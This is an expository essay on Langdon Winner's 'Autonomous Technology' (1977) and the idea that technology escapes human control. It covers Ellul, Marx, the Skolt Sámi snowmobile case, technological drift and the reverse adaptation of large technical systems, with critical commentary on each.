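# Langdon Winner's Autonomous Technology (1977) and the idea that technology escapes human control

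## The book's question and the writers it surveys

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is a work of political theory about the recurring belief that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. Winner, an American political theorist, found this belief in the writings of many careful people, though it seems odd, since people make tools for their own purposes. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that technical civilization had spread beyond anyone's power to control it, and compared it to a biological process. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned Americans that they were becoming the servants of a machine they had built to serve them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, even offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi state. Winner rejects the excuse, but he thinks it matters that Speer's European and American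 readers could make sense of it. He wants to know what experiences of modern life make such statements plausible, and how much truth there is in them.

The book grew out of Winner's time at Berkeley in the 1960s. In the preface he describes the University of California as having set out to be a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, then foundered over civil rights, Vietnam and militarism. He dates his first glimpse of his subject to December 1964, when the student activist Mario Savio told a crowd on the steps of Sproul Hall that a time comes when people must throw their bodies on the gears of the machine and stop it. Winner's teachers included the political theorists Sheldon Wolin, Hanna Pitkin, John Schaar and Norman Jacobson. Bennett (2021), in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, places all four in a "Berkeley School" whose members used the classics of political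 thought to examine a present-day political problem. Winner does the same with technology.

The other great influence was Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist. In a talk to the Ellul society, *Radical Upheavals in the Sixties and Since* (2016), Winner recalled filling the margins of one of Ellul's books with notes in the summer of 1967, when he was demonstrating against the war while working as an intern in the Army's information office at the Pentagon. He credited another of Ellul's books, *The Technological Society*, with leading him from conventional political theory to technology. By the time his own book appeared, he had moved to MIT, where colleagues including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum commented on drafts. He later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which announced in *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize* (2020) that the Society for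 Social Studies of Science had given him its career award.

### The words "technology" and "autonomous"

The word "technology" is itself part of the difficulty. Winner compares the 1909 edition of Webster's dictionary, which defined it as the science of the industrial arts, with the 1961 edition, which defined it as all the means a people uses to provide itself with the objects of material culture. He thinks even the later definition is too narrow for the way people now use the word, and he sees its vagueness as a sign that public language hasn't kept up with what people need to describe. He sets out four working terms, without claiming that everyone should use them. *Apparatus* means physical devices such as tools, machines, weapons and gadgets. *Technique* means skills, methods, procedures and routines. *Organization* means technical social arrangements such as factories, bureaucracies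 and armies. *Network* means a large system that links people and apparatus over great distances.

Winner uses *autonomous technology* as a general label for every claim that technology is somehow beyond human control. Some of these claims are about a process of change that steadily transforms the human world. Others are about large systems that seem to grow by themselves, or about individuals who must use a complex apparatus to survive and feel tiny beside it.

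To call something autonomous is to say that it governs itself, an idea that belongs to morals and politics. Immanuel Kant called the human will autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself, and heteronomous when something external, such as the deterministic laws of nature, rules it. A tool should be heteronomous, ruled by the will of its users. Calling technology autonomous therefore denies that human will governs it, and Winner asks what then remains of human will. Ellul's answer was that technique gains exactly the self-government that people lose. Winner reports this view without adopting it, but he does treat how far technology escapes control and how free its makers are as a single question.

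### Three assumptions about mastery

People say a thing is out of control only when they expected to control it. Winner argues that Western thinkers have pictured control over technology as a master's one-way command over a slave. Aristotle wrote that masters would need no slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself. Francis Bacon, the early advocate of experimental science, thought the ambition to extend humanity's dominion over nature was nobler than any ambition for power over other people. Consent, membership and participation, which are so important in the history of political thought, hardly enter this picture.

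The conventional view of technology rests on three assumptions: that people know best what they themselves have made, that they control it, and that technology is a neutral tool that does good or harm depending on how it is used. Winner grants that all three are clearly reasonable, but explains why he doubts them.

Winner questions the assumption that makers understand what they make, since they put it together using knowledge that works. He argues that technical knowledge is now so specialized that each person understands only a tiny part of the technology on which his or her life depends. Most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down, and the expert they call is just as lost outside the specialty. This does not quite contradict the assumption, which is about makers, and Winner admits that it is unclear how well people know their own technology. An engineer may understand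 a turbine perfectly well, but Winner's doubt has more force against a society's technology as a whole, which nobody designed and nobody can survey in full.

Winner collects reports that challenge the ordinary view of control, in which people control a technique because they design it for a definite purpose. The reports describe weapons systems, freeways and power networks that appear to expand by their own momentum, innovations with widespread consequences nobody intended, and systems that respond only to their own internal requirements. Even the managers of big technology have had to add more of it, in the form of cybernetics and "command and control", to coordinate the networks they already had. At this stage of the book these are only reports, which Winner calls "depositions", and the cases that might support them come later.

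Winner rejects the idea that technology is neutral, arguing that a technology favors some ends and blocks others. He asks who would say that industrial machinery was neutral toward the highest ideals of medieval society. He also points to Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, as a technocrat who found that huge technical systems could not do the basic jobs people had designed them to do, such as winning a war. McNamara's trouble is better evidence of lost control than of a lack of neutrality, because a tool that fails at its job might still be neutral. The medieval example is evidence against neutrality because the machinery worked and a way of life still disappeared.

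### Living machines and alienated labor

Novelists and filmmakers have expressed the idea most literally, as a machine that comes to life. Winner has little patience with the Hollywood version, in which a computer locks up its inventor, but he takes the better stories seriously as symbols. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, technicians record the movements of a machinist, Rudy Hertz, so that a computer can take over his whole job. Hertz is proud that they picked him out of thousands. Later, in a tavern, he puts a coin into a player piano and says that when you watch the keys go up and down, you can almost see a ghost sitting there playing.

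In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", a whole civilization lives far beneath the earth's surface, where a powerful and kindly Machine supplies everything people need, and they have shrunk in mind and body. They meet one another only through the Machine, which transmits a general idea of a person but not the finer expressions of the face. One young man, Kuno, crawls up to the surface and finds that he can breathe there without the Machine. He tells the others that people made the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so, and that it develops "but not on our lines".

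Winner concludes that the life in these machines is human life. People put their own powers of moving, working and thinking into a device, then encounter those powers as something foreign. Read this way, the stories are about dependence and don't require a conscious machine. (Winner notes that by the 1970s the same themes had passed into debates over artificial intelligence research.) The stories do require that people lose every bit of vitality they put into a device, a rule Winner compares to the conservation of energy. He describes this rule without arguing for it, and it is hardly obvious, since people also grow by using tools.

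Karl Marx held that people develop by working on nature, and that those who use a whole range of instruments develop a whole range of abilities. Under capitalism, workers still put their lives into what they make, but the product belongs to someone else and confronts them as a hostile power. *Capital* therefore describes the factory as a mechanical monster and the workman as its living appendage. Winner considers this the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, but he warns against making too much of it, since Marx thought control over machines had passed to the capitalists rather than vanished. A revolution would let freely associated producers run the machinery by a common plan. Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse later argued that the system no longer needs a ruling class to direct it, and Winner returns to the question of whether any ruling class does.

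### Acceleration and self-directing technique

At the Paris exposition of 1900, the American historian Henry Adams sensed a moral power in the huge dynamos on display, and compared it to the power that the first Christians had found in the Cross. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a sixty-fourfold increase. From this and similar figures he inferred a law of acceleration, as constant as any in mechanics, that would not slow to suit human convenience. Roderick Seidenberg and others later expressed the idea in terms of thermodynamics, comparing the stages of history to changes of state in a material system.

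Winner is unpersuaded. He says that the growth of America's population, the rise of its industrial cities and the shrinking of the western frontier would better explain the increase in coal production, and that historical laws that imitate physics usually explain events at the wrong level. The objection is a good one, because deliberate decisions to dig more coal could also produce a steep curve, so the curve by itself cannot show that nobody was deciding.

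Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964) proposed a mechanism by which technology escapes human control, and Winner calls the book the starting point for his own questions. Ellul used *la technique* to mean all the methods, in every field of human activity, that are rationally arrived at and absolutely efficient for their stage of development. His critics found this far too broad. Winner doubts "absolute efficiency" but otherwise defends the definition because it is close to what English speakers now mean by "technology".

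Ellul argued that technique augments itself. A new technique has uses in several fields and makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the automobile and the submarine. The more techniques there are, the more ways there are to combine them, so their number grows geometrically. Progress comes from the slow accumulation of small improvements, and once the conditions are in place, almost any trained person who works on a problem will find the solution. Genius therefore counts for little, and nobody picks the overall direction. Ellul accepted that individuals and governments make choices and that a particular technique can meet a barrier. But his claim was about the whole ensemble, which he treated as a reality distinct from the individuals who compose it, much as the sociologist Émile Durkheim had treated society.

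Winner rewrites this as a conditional claim that technique will expand rapidly if people everywhere seek and use innovations, if organized groups in every technical field work to produce them, and if there are existing techniques to recombine. This makes the expansion seem much less inevitable, because each condition describes a particular kind of society and could in principle stop being true.

Winner takes his central concept from Ellul, along with the habit of looking at technology as a whole instead of one invention at a time. He also defends Ellul against the complaint that he writes about technique as if it were a person who pursues and demands things. Winner replies that social scientists talk about "society" and "the family" in much the same way, and that Ellul's thesis was precisely that people have remade themselves in the image of their techniques.

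Winner is more critical of the substance of Ellul's argument. He objects that Ellul equated science with technique, when the two are still largely separate enterprises. Ellul also described discovery as a smooth, additive process, while historians of science find conflict and abrupt changes of direction. Finally, Winner argues, Ellul did not distinguish what happens in a laboratory from what happens when people put a discovery to use.

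Winner objects more strongly to Ellul's reductionism. He calls Ellul the most notorious of the reductionists and compares *The Technological Society* to a hall of mirrors built without an exit. If a reader suggests that planning or public opinion could check the growth of technique, Ellul replies that both are products of technique. Winner calls the argument unfalsifiable because it can accommodate every counterexample, and it can't be used to distinguish the parts of modern life that are out of control from those that are not. Still, he remarks that readers refute the book in dozens of ways and then lose sleep over it, and he proposes to learn from Ellul's vision without adopting his method.

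In chapter 3 Winner asks where the West's technical drive came from. Some of the writers he discusses blame a lust for power in human nature, while others blame the biblical grant of dominion over the earth or the Greek and Roman Stoics. He objects that none of them shows how a doctrine came to govern the everyday work of engineers, and that other cultures have damaged nature too. Northern China, for example, had lost its forests by the thirteenth century. Ellul, by contrast, held that religion and custom limited technique until the eighteenth century, when population growth, a flexible economy and the breakup of guilds and communes removed those limits. For this reason Winner denies that Ellul was, strictly speaking, a technological determinist, someone who thinks technology is the basic condition of social life in every age. In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, however,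 Hanks and Hanks count determinism among Ellul's main theses. Winner prefers Ellul's account to the others because it reveals how narrow technical work is, but he thinks Ellul overstated his case by tracing war and totalitarianism to a single cause.

### Kateb, Melman and Winner's reply

Some people think the whole inquiry is misconceived, and Winner quotes two of them near the start. One, George Kateb, scoffed in *Utopia and Its Enemies* (1963) at the notion that machines will develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants. He thought it expressed only a dread and dislike of machinery, which he ranked among the "stalest" feelings of the age. People who felt this way, he argued, would miss the utopian possibilities that machines offer.

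In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), Seymour Melman objected on political grounds to the idea that technology escapes human control. He was answering Ralph Lapp, a nuclear physicist who doubted that the United States could still control its arms industry. Melman wrote that people can be captives only of other people. Anyone who believes that a weapons system has run away by itself will stop looking for the top officials who make the decisions, and so will give up the best chance of changing them.

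Winner agrees that both criticisms make sense. He admits that his approach is one-sided and leaves out much that is important in politics, and that the idea of autonomous technology has sometimes been associated with antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He replies that the more obvious ways of discussing politics and technology miss some significant questions, and that one way to raise them is to start with the complaint in its most vivid form and work back from the symptom to a diagnosis.

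This defense answers Kateb fairly well, since Winner does not believe in machines with wills either. Melman is harder to answer, because in any given case either somebody chose the outcome or nobody did, and a vivid complaint cannot establish which. If investigators keep finding a general or a contractor who wanted the result and had the power to get it, then Melman was right and the talk of runaway systems was a distraction. The defense shows that the idea deserves consideration, but whether it is true depends on the particular cases.

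Winner expects readers to ask whether he really maintains that technology is out of control, and he declines to give a general yes or no. He says a reasonable answer is possible only for one specific claim at a time, because some of the dilemmas are more serious than others and some of the formulations more solid. He aims to find the rational core in positions that are sometimes less than rational, and to let readers judge each one. He starts with the claims about technological change.

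## How technical change escapes choice

People often say that nothing can stop technical progress, and also that free people choose it at every step. Langdon Winner opens "Engines of Change," the second chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, with this paradox, which he finds in both scholarship and subway conversations. The labor economist Clark Kerr wrote that the world had turned toward industrial society and could not turn back. The economic historian W. W. Rostow compared industrialization to an aircraft taking off. Yet the same literature describes many inventors, investors and governments making decisions that they could have made differently.

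Scholars often compromise by saying that people choose freely within limits that the historical process sets. Winner thinks this does not solve the puzzle, and that the critics of technology have trouble with it too. Jacques Ellul insisted that people could still change course, but he made his predictions as though they never would. Winner therefore asks two narrower questions. Are there important points in technical change where human will does not decide the result? And have people become so attached to technical expansion that they can choose only its next step?

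Winner quickly rejects the popular idea that machines evolve like species and people merely carry them from one generation to the next. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expected machines to replace humanity and saw no reason to regret it. Winner objects that anyone who describes history in categories that leave out human decisions will naturally find no decisions in it.

### Discoveries that someone else would have made

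The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber noticed that the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements were each developed by several people working independently at about the same time. If Alexander Graham Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Kroeber argued, Elisha Gray or someone else would have done so within a year or two. Winner wonders whether such developments seem inevitable only when we look at society as a whole, where individuals are hardly visible. If they really are inevitable, he reasons, some of the people involved should have noticed, so he turns to what scientists have said about their own work.

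In 1945 Werner Heisenberg and other German physicists, then prisoners of the Allies, learned that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared he would harm himself. As Heisenberg reconstructed the conversation from memory, he told his colleagues that Hahn bore no special guilt because he had only happened to be in the right place at the right time. If Hahn had not discovered fission, Heisenberg argued, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

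The American mathematician Norbert Wiener reached a similar conclusion in 1947. He founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and animals, and feared that his work would help concentrate power in the hands of the unscrupulous. But he thought that if he and his colleagues suppressed it, they would only leave the field to the most irresponsible engineers.

This testimony shows that some eminent scientists felt helpless, but it is weaker evidence that they were. Heisenberg's argument also relieved him and his friends of blame, and he allowed for a delay of a few years, which could have mattered greatly in wartime. Winner says there is little evidence that scientists have ever suppressed their work for fear of its effects. In a note, he concedes that such evidence might never come to light and says he has met scientists who claimed to have dropped research with possible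 military uses.

In 1974 and 1975, an international group of molecular biologists suspended part of their research on DNA because it might endanger human life. Winner calls this the first such moratorium in memory and "predictably" a short one. The scientists resumed work after deciding that existing safeguards were adequate, and during their meetings people warned that high school students might soon be able to do the same experiments. Winner uses the episode to illustrate how hard it is to interfere with research, and he says that any suggestion of a slowdown is unthinkable. But the biologists did consider a slowdown and carry it out. Their decision to end it was also deliberate, whether or not it was a good one, because they based it on a judgment about safety.

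J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, explained at a 1954 security hearing why he had changed his mind about developing the hydrogen bomb. He said the 1949 program was a "tortured thing" that one could argue against on technical grounds, but by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Heisenberg and Wiener thought that someone else would do the work if they refused, but Oppenheimer was attracted by the work itself. An agreement among rivals to stop would not have removed that attraction.

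### Determinism, and what Winner keeps from Marx

A discovery does not always change society. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but the engine remained a toy and the cart was used only to wheel a god onto the stage. Modern societies put inventions to work quickly, and Winner is interested in the effects these inventions have beyond the ones people wanted.

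In an everyday sense every technology determines something, since a machine that produced no definite result would be useless. Technological determinism in the strong sense is a much larger claim, made up of two hypotheses:

1. The technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of social life.
2. Changes in technology are the single most important source of change in society.

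Few thinkers have accepted both without hedging. The anthropologist Leslie White came close when he described culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that technology determines the other two.

Some critics object that nobody can separate technology's effects from those of climate, religion, markets and everything else that affects a society, so nobody can show that technology matters most. Societies also shape their tools, which is why Japanese technology differs from Italian technology that does roughly the same job. Others object that people remain free to choose whether to use a technology. The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Winner accepts that nobody can prove technology matters most, but he thinks people who make one of these objections and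 then drop the subject are avoiding an important question, because railroads and electrification plainly shaped modern life.

To examine that question, Winner turns to Karl Marx. By *forces of production* Marx meant, roughly, a society's tools and machines and the energy and labor that drive them. *Relations of production* are the organized relationships in which people work, including the division of labor, property and class. Marx generally held that changes in the forces change the relations. The handmill, he wrote, gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam mill a society with the industrial capitalist. He also noted that the relations have some influence on the forces, since a finer division of labor leads to new inventions.

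Winner thinks Marxism failed as a predictive science, but he keeps three of Marx's observations. Each generation inherits its productive forces from the last rather than choosing them. Technology also changes what people need. People came to see soap as a necessity only after industry could make plenty of it, and a general need to travel becomes, in time, a need for cars and airlines. Finally, Marx wrote that the division of labor in manufacturing took shape "behind the backs" of the people involved. In Winner's reading, inventors and owners make real choices, but most social change consists of many partial adaptations whose overall result nobody chose.

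Winner's example is an oil spill. Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and engineers chose the designs. But when a badly built tanker breaks up on the rocks, Winner finds it strange to say that "we" chose the ship, the company, the rules under which it sailed and the oil on the beach. Nobody remembers being consulted. Winner may be right, but his example combines two complaints. One is that a few people made choices that bound everyone else. This is an old problem of political power, and the critic Seymour Melman would have looked for those people. The other is that nobody chose the total result, and only this complaint supports the idea that technical change escapes human choice.

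### The Skolts and the snowmobile

Winner's best case comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps of northern Finland (now usually called the Skolt Sámi) before and after they took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The Skolts of the Sevettijärvi area lived by herding reindeer. Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* reports that a schoolteacher bought the region's first snowmobile in late 1961 and used it mainly for fishing trips and hauling wood. Herders soon saw that it could speed up their own work, and this was all they set out to achieve.

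The wealthier herders bought snowmobiles first. A machine cost about $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, according to an early report from the region, *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971). The report looks mainly at the neighboring Utsjoki district, where four prosperous and influential men started using snowmobiles in the winter of 1962–63. They gained such an advantage that the others had to buy machines they could hardly afford or give up herding. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by reindeer sled, who was about seventy, finally bought a snowmobile too.

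Before snowmobiles, Skolt herders spent the winter close to their animals, which kept the reindeer fairly tame. Snowmobiles let them leave the animals alone and round them up quickly, so they abandoned winter herding. The reindeer went wild, and after that only an organized group of snowmobiles could gather them. Fertility and numbers fell sharply, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles may not have been the only cause of losses in the region, since Müller-Wille and Pelto report that several hundred reindeer starved in one Utsjoki district in the spring of 1968, after an unusually harsh winter.

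Families also had to pay cash for snowmobiles, fuel and repairs. Many sold animals to raise the money and eventually had too few left to continue. Pelto called this new dependence on outside energy and goods "de-localization". Some Skolts prospered, while others became unemployed, which their culture had not known, or swallowed their pride and worked for wages. Prosperous families could buy washing machines, telephones and chain saws, which people were starting to see as needs. The highly egalitarian society became unequal "almost overnight", in Winner's words.

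Winner's summary is imprecise in places. He writes that the machines replaced dogsleds and allowed a single annual roundup, but Müller-Wille and Pelto describe reindeer sleds in Utsjoki, where the main roundups increased from one or two a season to six. These discrepancies barely weaken his argument that the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing when they bought the machines and yet "never knew what hit them".

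The first purchases were more or less free choices, but later ones were much less free because the early buyers had changed what would happen to anyone who refused. Each herder could act sensibly at every step and still help produce an inequality that none of them had proposed. Pelto rejected both "techno-economic determinism" and a purely cultural explanation, since individual skill and temperament affected how people coped. Winner takes from him a distinction between choosing something and adapting to conditions created by a new technology.

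Determinism is no better an explanation, because snowmobiles had different effects elsewhere. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, reports that they never replaced reindeer transport in most of the Russian tundra. Distances were long, and fuel and spare parts were scarce. Soviet planners preferred helicopters and large tracked vehicles, and Nenets herders could already sit comfortably on reindeer sledges while they worked. Herders in the Murmansk region, which has better roads and more towns, accepted the snowmobile more widely. Nakada (2021), in *Reindeer Sleds and Snowmobiles*, concludes from four cases in the Republic of Sakha that the Finnish pattern is not universal.

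Deliberate policy has also affected the Skolts. All of them drew on reindeer for a living in 1951, but only a quarter did by 2002, according to *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (Itkonen 2018). Itkonen blames both mechanization and the concentration of ownership, which the Finnish state encouraged after 1995 by subsidizing only herders with at least 80 reindeer. About 85 percent of the Sevettijärvi herders objected to the policy. Because identifiable people made that decision, Winner's idea of adaptation without choice fits the 1960s much better.

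### Technological drift

Winner calls this kind of change *technological drift*. Many innovations, each with a narrow purpose, interact in ways nobody foresaw, and their combined results accumulate without anyone choosing them. The term suits his evidence better than "determinism" because a drifting society has no fixed destination.

Drift poses a problem for the American theory of pluralist democracy, which runs from James Madison to the political scientist Robert Dahl. In this theory, people recognize their interests, organize around them and bargain with other organized groups. But people can't organize against a harm they don't know is coming. By the time city dwellers notice the pollution, or citizens notice what computerized records have done to their privacy, the change has happened and may be irreversible. A group that forms at this stage can ask for compensation or a fairer share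 of the benefits, but it is too late to take part in the original decision. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", after the idea of closing the barn door once the horses have left.

Reformers of the time proposed a remedy called technology assessment. Researchers would study the likely effects of new technologies and publish the results, and government would encourage the people affected to take part in the debate. A 1969 National Academy of Sciences report argued that no institution was responsible for making the strongest possible case against a technical trend, and that people therefore presumed new technologies harmless.

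Winner argues that research cannot remove uncertainty about the consequences of technology, because every kind of action has uncertain consequences. Solon of Athens warned that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. According to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, this is because every action affects other people, who respond with actions of their own, so the chain of consequences has no natural end. Friedrich Nietzsche mocked the utilitarians, who judge an action by its results, for seeing perhaps only five steps ahead.

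Winner is more convincing when he argues that ignorance is only part of the trouble. Anyone could have predicted that cities would get louder, and people could have limited the noise before it damaged their health, but hardly anyone tried. More studies do not help if people will not act on them. Even the Academy's report denied any wish to "curb or restrain" technology. Still, this shows only that assessment is not enough by itself. Earlier research and louder opposition might do a lot of good against harms that people did not expect, such as the side effects of a new drug.

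Winner explains the inaction by claiming that unintended consequences are "not not intended". He means first that the people who introduce a technology rarely plan anything to prevent its side effects. He also argues that everyone knows technology does more than its makers have in mind, and that modern societies count on these extra effects and call them progress. Working out in advance what computers would do to civilized life, and allowing only that, would have gone against how such societies proceed. The unplanned results have therefore become part of the intention. In later work Winner called a similar habit "technological somnambulism", meaning that people willingly sleepwalk through changes in the conditions of human life.

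The second claim does not generally follow from the first. A driver who never checks his brakes has failed to guard against a crash and may be to blame for one, but he did not intend it. A result that nobody imagined also differs from one that somebody foresaw and accepted. The schoolteacher who took a snowmobile fishing did not, in any useful sense, intend class divisions among the Skolts. An official who expects a highway to destroy a neighborhood and builds it anyway is much closer to intending the damage.

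Winner is more convincing when he writes about general policy. A government that promotes innovation in the hope of benefits nobody can yet name has knowingly accepted that there will be surprises. It cannot treat every bad one as simple misfortune, because it chose to take the risk even if it didn't intend the particular harm. But his "we" makes this responsibility look more evenly shared than it is, because the people who are harmed are often not the ones who chose the risk. He also says that technology is most productive when nobody foresees or controls its full range of results. His examples show only that unforeseen uses can be valuable, and he doesn't compare innovation under looser and tighter control.

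### The technological imperative

Winner distinguishes the side effects of an innovation from the changes needed to make it work at all. He defines the *technological imperative* by saying that technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments. His reasoning is a simple conditional: if you want X, and you have chosen M as the means to X, then you must supply everything M needs to work.

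A car is of little use without fuel, repair shops and highways, and each of these needs its own suppliers. Some requirements are *instrumental*, meaning that the device needs other devices, skills and organizations. Others are *economic*, meaning that it needs resources such as energy, materials and labor. A new technique can even create a shortage, as when hearts became scarce after surgeons learned to transplant them.

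The historian David Landes traced such a chain through the industrial revolution. Textile machinery increased the demand for steam engines, and both the engines and the machines needed coal and iron. The growing traffic in these goods encouraged people to build railroads and steamships, which needed more coal and iron. People can also start meeting a technology's requirements before they have it. Countries that want to industrialize study those that already have, then rebuild their schools, laws and customs to prepare for machines they do not yet own. A study of side effects would miss these changes, because people make them on purpose and in advance.

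The imperative gains moral force when people depend on a technology to live. If a society runs its homes and hospitals on electricity, Winner writes, it must build enough power plants to meet the need, and anyone who objects looks malicious or mad. He is describing an attitude, and dependence on electricity does not justify it. Hospitals need power, but that does not make every new demand for electricity a need, or more plants the only response, since people can also use less.

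The conditional still lets people reverse their first choice. Anyone who finds the requirements too burdensome can abandon M and look for another means, or stop pursuing X. Winner compares having a technology to having a child, and says that once people have made the original choice they must continue until the whole system of means is in place. This claim is too strong as a matter of logic, but it is often close to the truth in practice, because people give up the old means while they build the new one.

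Within about four years of the first snowmobiles, herders in Utsjoki, in northern Finland, had abandoned their reindeer sleds and sold the draft animals. Stammler reports that experts agree the Nordic herders cannot go back to reindeer transport. Herders in Russia had kept their reindeer teams, so they could rely on them again when the Soviet Union collapsed and the subsidized helicopters and tracked vehicles disappeared. One herder told Stammler that reindeer get their fuel from the pasture, and that if one breaks down you can eat it and drive on with the rest.

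Smaller reversals were possible even in Utsjoki. Müller-Wille and Pelto found that herders there stopped using dogs to drive reindeer into the corral when the snowmobiles came, but later brought the dogs back. They still had dogs and knew how to work with them. However, keeping an older method takes money and effort, and Winner points out that people rarely know all of a technology's requirements when they adopt it. So they have to decide whether to keep the old method before they know if they will need it.

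## How technical systems come to set their own ends

The snowmobile's effects on the Skolts are an example of technological drift, in which results accumulate without anyone planning or directing them. Winner makes a different claim about large technical systems that are already in operation. These have managers, budgets and official goals, so people do direct them. But a system's own requirements also do much to determine its course, and the people who run and use it seldom acknowledge this. For Winner, such a system is like a car that still has a driver, but one whose relationship to the car has become "problematic". The phrase "unacknowledged logics" is a useful summary of these influences, but it comes from a reader, not from Winner.

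The two claims imply different remedies. Better forecasts might help a society that is drifting, but they would do much less about a power company whose managers know where they are going.

In the ordinary picture of tool use, a person wants something, chooses a tool, uses it and checks the result against the original wish. Winner thinks hardly anyone goes through all these steps with a large system. Consumers take part only at the end, when they enjoy its products, and he calls this *utilization* to distinguish it from use. Employees take part in the middle, where they must follow its procedures. He describes complex technologies as tools without handles, or with handles that are very hard to reach.

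### Reverse adaptation in people

Winner uses the term *reverse adaptation* for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Mars Hill Audio, an audio journal that has published an extract from the book, connects this idea with the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton wrote that technique turns means into ends until know-how has a value of its own.

Efficiency and speed are sensible standards for an assembly line, but people also apply them to leisure, learning and conversation. Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as a way to take in the most information per minute. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to go for a walk and ponder what they had read. Winner thinks people who work under such standards all day extend them to the rest of their lives. He doesn't claim that this is inevitable, but he offers little evidence that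 most people do it, and those who have to hurry at work might equally want to slow down at home.

Winner's examples of measurement are stronger. American high-school seniors spent much of their time practicing for the College Board's computer-scored, multiple-choice entrance tests. The tests didn't measure writing, and teachers feared that pupils were losing the ability to write. Winner took the case from a 1976 newspaper report headlined "Writing Test for College is Urged", so people had noticed the problem and wanted to correct it. But the teachers' remedy was another test, and they told the College Board that schools would not value writing until the Board examined it, which is very close to Winner's point.

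He had a similar experience when a researcher asked about his attitudes to the gas company. He wasn't sure he had any, but he produced some by choosing from the printed answers. He had strong views about the private ownership of public utilities, but the form had no space for them.

### From interdependence to control over ends

Winner then applies reverse adaptation to whole organizations, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

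1. Large systems join many parts that people once built and ran separately, so the parts come to depend on one another and on other systems.
2. An organization that depends on things outside its control is always at risk of disruption.
3. Its managers therefore plan far ahead and try to bring those things under their control.
4. The purposes that the system serves also come from outside, from buyers, voters and legislators who may change their minds. They are one more source of uncertainty.
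5. The managers therefore have a reason to control those purposes too.

The risk in the second step is what Winner calls *apraxia*, a medical word for the inability to perform coordinated movements. He uses it for the halt or chaos that follows when a vital link in a technical system fails. His examples are the accidental blackout on the American East Coast in 1965 and the deliberate energy crisis after the Middle East war of 1973. Fear of apraxia helps give the technological imperative its moral force, because people outside the organization also depend on its services.

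The first three steps are hard to dispute, since a steel mill without coal stops. The new step, from controlling supplies to controlling purposes, is less secure, because a company facing uncertain demand can instead find out what customers want and supply it before its rivals do. Winner partly answers this by distinguishing interdependence from plain dependence. A household depends on the electric company, but the company would scarcely notice the loss of one household. This explains why a single customer can't steer a big system, but not why customers can't do so together or through a legislature. On Winner's argument, then, managers have a motive to control the ends they serve, and often the power to try, but only actual cases can show how often they succeed.

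### The five patterns

Winner describes five forms that reverse adaptation takes in large systems. He usually writes that "the system" seeks or discovers something. He explains that "the system" is a large body of people and equipment, that the people in it are fully present and thinking, and that the behavior belongs to the whole. In his examples, though, managers and officials take the actions.

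Technical systems may control the markets they sell in. Winner follows John Kenneth Galbraith, who said that a big firm can take over its suppliers, use its size to set prices for smaller firms, or fix amounts and prices in long contracts. Technical systems may also control the politicians and regulators meant to control them, as American railroads, oil companies and utilities often did. Some of Winner's best examples of this are public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers.

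An organization that has finished its job may look for another. After landing people on the Moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, journeys to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies among the asteroids. According to Winner, the basic argument each time was that the country should not let this great team of people and equipment fall apart. He similarly says that aircraft manufacturers, and the cities that depend on them, need contracts for new bombers that the nation itself may not need.

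These examples show what organizations asked for, and they did not always get it. Winner includes the American supersonic airliner among them, but elsewhere in the book he mentions the "veto" of a supersonic transport program, so politicians could refuse at least sometimes. Keeping a skilled team together can also be a good reason to give it work, if the country will need the team later and rebuilding it would be expensive.

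In the fourth pattern, organizations use advertising to create the needs they serve. Winner refuses to call these needs false, because people really do have them, and says only that they are not autonomous. He considers the objection that human needs have always depended on what a society could offer, and replies that deliberate manipulation of needs is now much greater than in any earlier period. This may well be true, but he does not measure the increase.

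Finally, an organization that has stopped growing may find a crisis. It can announce a shortage or a threat, as the Defense Department did whenever it discovered a "gap" between American and foreign weapons. Winner accepts that a shortage may be real, but he objects that the organization often has nearly all the information about it, so outsiders cannot ask what caused it or what else they might do.

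The power companies combined the last two patterns. They spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis. Winner calls this double reverse adaptation. It is his most persuasive example, because the companies had helped create the demand they then cited as a reason to expand.

Winner hypothesizes that reverse adaptation will determine more of what people do as large technical systems come to dominate more of social life. He does not say that all such systems behave this way.

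### Technocracy and technological politics

Many earlier writers had thought the political danger of technology was technocracy, or rule by people with technical expertise. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon had welcomed technocracy. He designed a parliament in which engineers and a few artists would plan the future of France, scientists would review the plans, and industrialists would carry them out. Galbraith thought something like technocracy had already arrived in the big corporation, where power had passed from the owners to the many specialists who took part in its decisions, a group he called the "technostructure".

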